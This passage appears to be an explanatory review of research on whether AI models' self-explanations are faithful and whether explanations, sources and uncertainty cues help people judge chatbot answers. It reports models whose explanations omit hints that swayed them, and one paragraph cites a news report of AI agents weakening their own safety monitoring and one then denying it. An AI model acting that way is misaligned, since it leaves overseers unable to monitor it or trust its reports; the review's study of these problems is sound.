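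To test a model's explanations of its own answers, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as a note that an expert prefers C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one condition, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. Cues of this kind lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cue and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that reason at length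 before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated it with DeepSeek-R1 and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 74.8% of the answers the hint had influenced. The result probably differs because the paper used more explicit hints and counted more kinds of statement as a mention, and because the model may have changed in the meantime.

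Which text people read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that 12 open-weight reasoning models gave under the influence of misleading hints.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in its final answer | 0.5% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read the reasoning would have found the hint in about 88% of cases, while someone who read only the final answer would have found it in about 33%.

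The hint test has its own limits. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some changes in its answers may have nothing to do with the hint. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. The test also works only when hints sway a model's answers, which happens less often with newer models.

### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

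Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that does not depend on tricking the model. It resembles the one Hase and Bansal gave students, except that other language models made the predictions. A model first answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The predictors then had to say what it would answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

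gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped with every model, and the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

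This is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information, though some of it may not come from the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain for the GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The other four families showed smaller drops. So most of the benefit seems to come from having a sensible reason for the answer, and a small but consistent part from the model explaining itself.

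Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

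Some self-explanations are easy to check. A user can ask a model to rewrite the input so that its answer would change, then run the new version to see whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit of size among closed commercial models, so it is uncertain how far that trend continues. A successful rewrite also shows only that that change affects the answer, and many other changes might too.

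The models in these experiments had no obvious reason to hide anything, but an AI agent that has done something it was not supposed to do may have one. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and that one of them had then denied it.

### Language models intelligible by design

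A few researchers have tried to build language models that people can read, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues gave each token in the vocabulary 16 fixed lists of numbers, which work a little like the senses of a word in a dictionary. Each list raises or lowers the score of every possible next token by an amount that anyone can look up, and the model adds up these contributions from all the text so far. When the researchers weakened one of the lists for the names of professions, the model relied less on gender stereotypes to choose between "he" and "she".

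The Backpack model resembles a GA2M in that it adds up fixed contributions, but an ordinary black-box network sets how much each list counts in a given sentence. A person can therefore read the contributions but not the rule for weighting them. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens also means some 800,000 lists to read, compared with 56 terms in the pneumonia model. The Backpack model only matched the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

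Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models in which almost all the connections were zero, so that a person could trace the few that remained. For example, they traced how a model determines whether a piece of computer code needs a single or double quotation mark. They had not found a way to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, and leading chatbots probably have at least hundreds of billions.

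Both projects let people read or change particular parts of a small model, whereas a doctor can read and edit a whole GA2M term by term. An expert could correct the pneumonia model by redrawing its one asthma graph. A chatbot's knowledge of asthma is spread across its weights, and nobody can yet list everything that changing them would affect.

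## Do explanations help people judge what a chatbot says?

Most people decide whether to believe a chatbot by reading what it writes. Few will examine its weights or run it 32 times on altered text. Sometimes a chatbot explains another model's prediction, and software can calculate the explanation from that model. More often it explains its own answer, and writes both the answer and the reasons.

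### Asking questions about another model

Participants in the experiments with Gloria, the virtual agent, wanted to ask her questions, but she could only use prepared phrases. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a classifier, such as how important body mass index is for a diabetes model's predictions. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language, other software runs the command on the classifier, and a template turns the result into a sentence.

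The language model therefore can't make up an explanation, though it can mistranslate the question. On test questions about the diabetes data, it produced exactly the intended command 77% of the time. To rank features, TalkToModel runs LIME with four kernel widths and also runs a version of SHAP. It then slightly alters the top features in each ranking and shows the ranking for which this changes the prediction most, so the user doesn't have to choose a kernel width.

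Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of charts and menus. The participants were 45 health care workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five with each tool.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health care workers: questions attempted | 74.7% | 86.2% |
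| Health care workers: attempted questions answered correctly | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions attempted | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: attempted questions answered correctly | 62.5% | 100% |

Health care workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting the questions they gave up on. The median time per question for all participants was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

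Much of the gain probably came from easier navigation. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions that required people to find the right tab, select a patient and rank the features. The questions were about what the model did, and participants never had to decide whether to follow its predictions.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested how 306 people used an AI's advice on loan applications. Each participant judged ten applications and could change their decisions after seeing the advice, which was right for seven of the ten. One group saw only the advice. The others could also look up five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. They used a dashboard, a chatbot with menus of questions, or a GPT-4 agent that answered anything they typed.

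| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu conversation | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Gave up a wrong decision for right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right decision despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

All the explanation tools made people more likely to abandon a correct decision. This effect was significantly worse with the GPT-4 agent than with the dashboard, and people who used the agent were also the worst at identifying the features that influenced the model's output. They took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 minutes for people who saw only the advice, so they were not rushing. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Another version of the conversation directed people back to the features they had given as their own reasons, but it did not significantly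 change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary menu version.

The figures for wrong advice are fairly uncertain because each person saw only three wrong recommendations. The GPT-4 agent was also not in the plan the researchers registered in advance.

In their abstract, He and colleagues report better understanding and higher trust with the conversation than with the dashboard, but their tests showed no significant difference in either. The dashboard and the menu conversations made the AI seem more understandable and predictable than advice alone did, but not more reliable. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation think they understand the system better than they do.

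The two experiments are compatible. Conversation is a quick way to find out what a model does, but a loan officer who learns that credit history most influenced a prediction still does not know whether the applicant will repay. Being able to ask questions therefore gave people what Gloria's audience wanted, but it did not make them better judges of the advice.

In *Voice Assistants' Accountability through Explanatory Dialogues*, Alizadeh, Tolmie and colleagues (2024) followed 19 households for 19 months as they used a feature that let them ask Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why it had done something. Alexa often answered with a single reply that ignored the context.

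### Reasons in the same voice as the answer

A chatbot explains its answers in equally fluent prose whether they are right or wrong, and its explanations may leave out what influenced the answers. Anyone can check an AI's verdict on a beer review by reading the review, but people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can't easily check its reasons. A human-like manner may also raise trust by itself, as Gloria's presence seems to have done.

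Some people also take a chatbot's reasons as an account of how it works. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Many believed its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers, but three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

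The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong on four of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
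|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it did.

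Sources alone had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

Chatbots may still have good reason to explain their answers. Theta was right only half the time, and at that accuracy people did best with sources alone, getting 52.6% of questions right, compared with 51.5% when they also had explanations. Kim and colleagues point out that this could change with a more accurate chatbot. If people behaved the same way with one that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% right with both explanations and sources (0.9 × 79.9 + 0.1 × 23.1), 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. The explanations would help people on average but make the chatbot's rarer mistakes harder to catch.

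### Links that few people open

The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still usually got the wrong answer, but they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on a question.

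People seem to check just as rarely with real chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots that give references. Users checked references most often with ChatGPT, yet they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4, and people tended to accept answers without checking them, even from systems with less accurate references.

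Links can therefore raise trust among people who never open them, much as the placebo explanations in the diet app seemed to. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that showing where information came from raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation they tested, though only for factual or technical questions. People's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. This extra trust is a drawback if a chatbot's links are broken or irrelevant, and the favourable result with Theta provides little evidence about such links.

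Putting the evidence next to each claim could make checking easier. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that does this for questions about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on the model significantly less. Several had little time to edit the model's answers, which may be why their doubts did not change what they did.

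### Contradictions and displayed reasoning

Readers can sometimes spot a mistake from the explanation alone. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not.

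This shows that some people read explanations critically, but most people still accepted the contradictory ones. The researchers did not introduce the contradictions deliberately. They occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways, and only with wrong answers. People who read critically might also reject a right answer if its explanation were muddled.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing a chatbot's reasoning helps people find its mistakes. They split 125 high school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave them eight difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right.

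| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw none, and no more wrong ones. Those who saw the full reasoning also judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides. The paper concludes that displayed reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement, but its figures don't really support the first claim.

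The second claim is plausible but uncertain. Each figure in the table comes from about 100 judgements and could be off by 10 points either way, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% may be due to chance. Showing both sides did not significantly improve decisions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with reviews.

Ratings of helpfulness were again a poor guide to how well people judged the answers. People called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. People may take reasoning that is hard to follow as a warning, in which case a company that makes it easier to follow could remove a useful signal.

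People may also judge the reasoning by the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people flawed reasoning and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer. Those with more trust in the model tended to notice fewer errors.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The study is small, and people can become more accurate just by following a model that is usually right, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

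### Saying how sure the model is

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. The explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words), or about nine words with only the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers that had longer explanations.

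The researchers used AUC to measure how well people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the ordinary explanations did not convey.

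Steyvers and colleagues then looked at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. People's estimates were more accurate in these cases, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by selecting matching cases afterwards, and nobody used a chatbot that always expressed its uncertainty this way.

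Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39%. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

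In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four. They could also search the web or open links. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it for each word, each step of the reasoning or the whole answer.

Marking uncertain words made people agree with the chatbot more often. Uncertainty scores for each step or for the whole answer did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked less themselves, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers did not adjust the uncertainty scores that the methods produced, and such scores are often too low when the answer is wrong, which could discourage people from checking it.

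The way a chatbot words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from pictures. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the chatbot or wrongly rejecting its advice.

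### Old models and rare mistakes

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, and Kim and colleagues generated Theta's responses in the summer of 2024. Even the 2026 experiments on displayed reasoning and medical uncertainty used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. The benefit of contradictions may not carry over to newer models, because a better model should contradict itself less often, including when it is wrong. The gap between a model's internal confidence and the confidence its words convey may also have changed. He and colleagues' results with a GPT-4 agent could differ with a newer model that is better at pointing out doubtful advice. People's reluctance to open links is more likely to persist, since it depends less on the model.

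Several of the experiments also made the chatbot wrong half the time, to get enough mistakes to study. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of overreliance implies that checking is less worthwhile when mistakes are rare. If avoiding a mistake is worth ten minutes of someone's time, checking is worth up to five minutes when the chatbot is wrong half the time, but only 30 seconds when it is wrong 5% of the time. People who use an accurate chatbot therefore have good reason to check less than these participants did, and will probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes.
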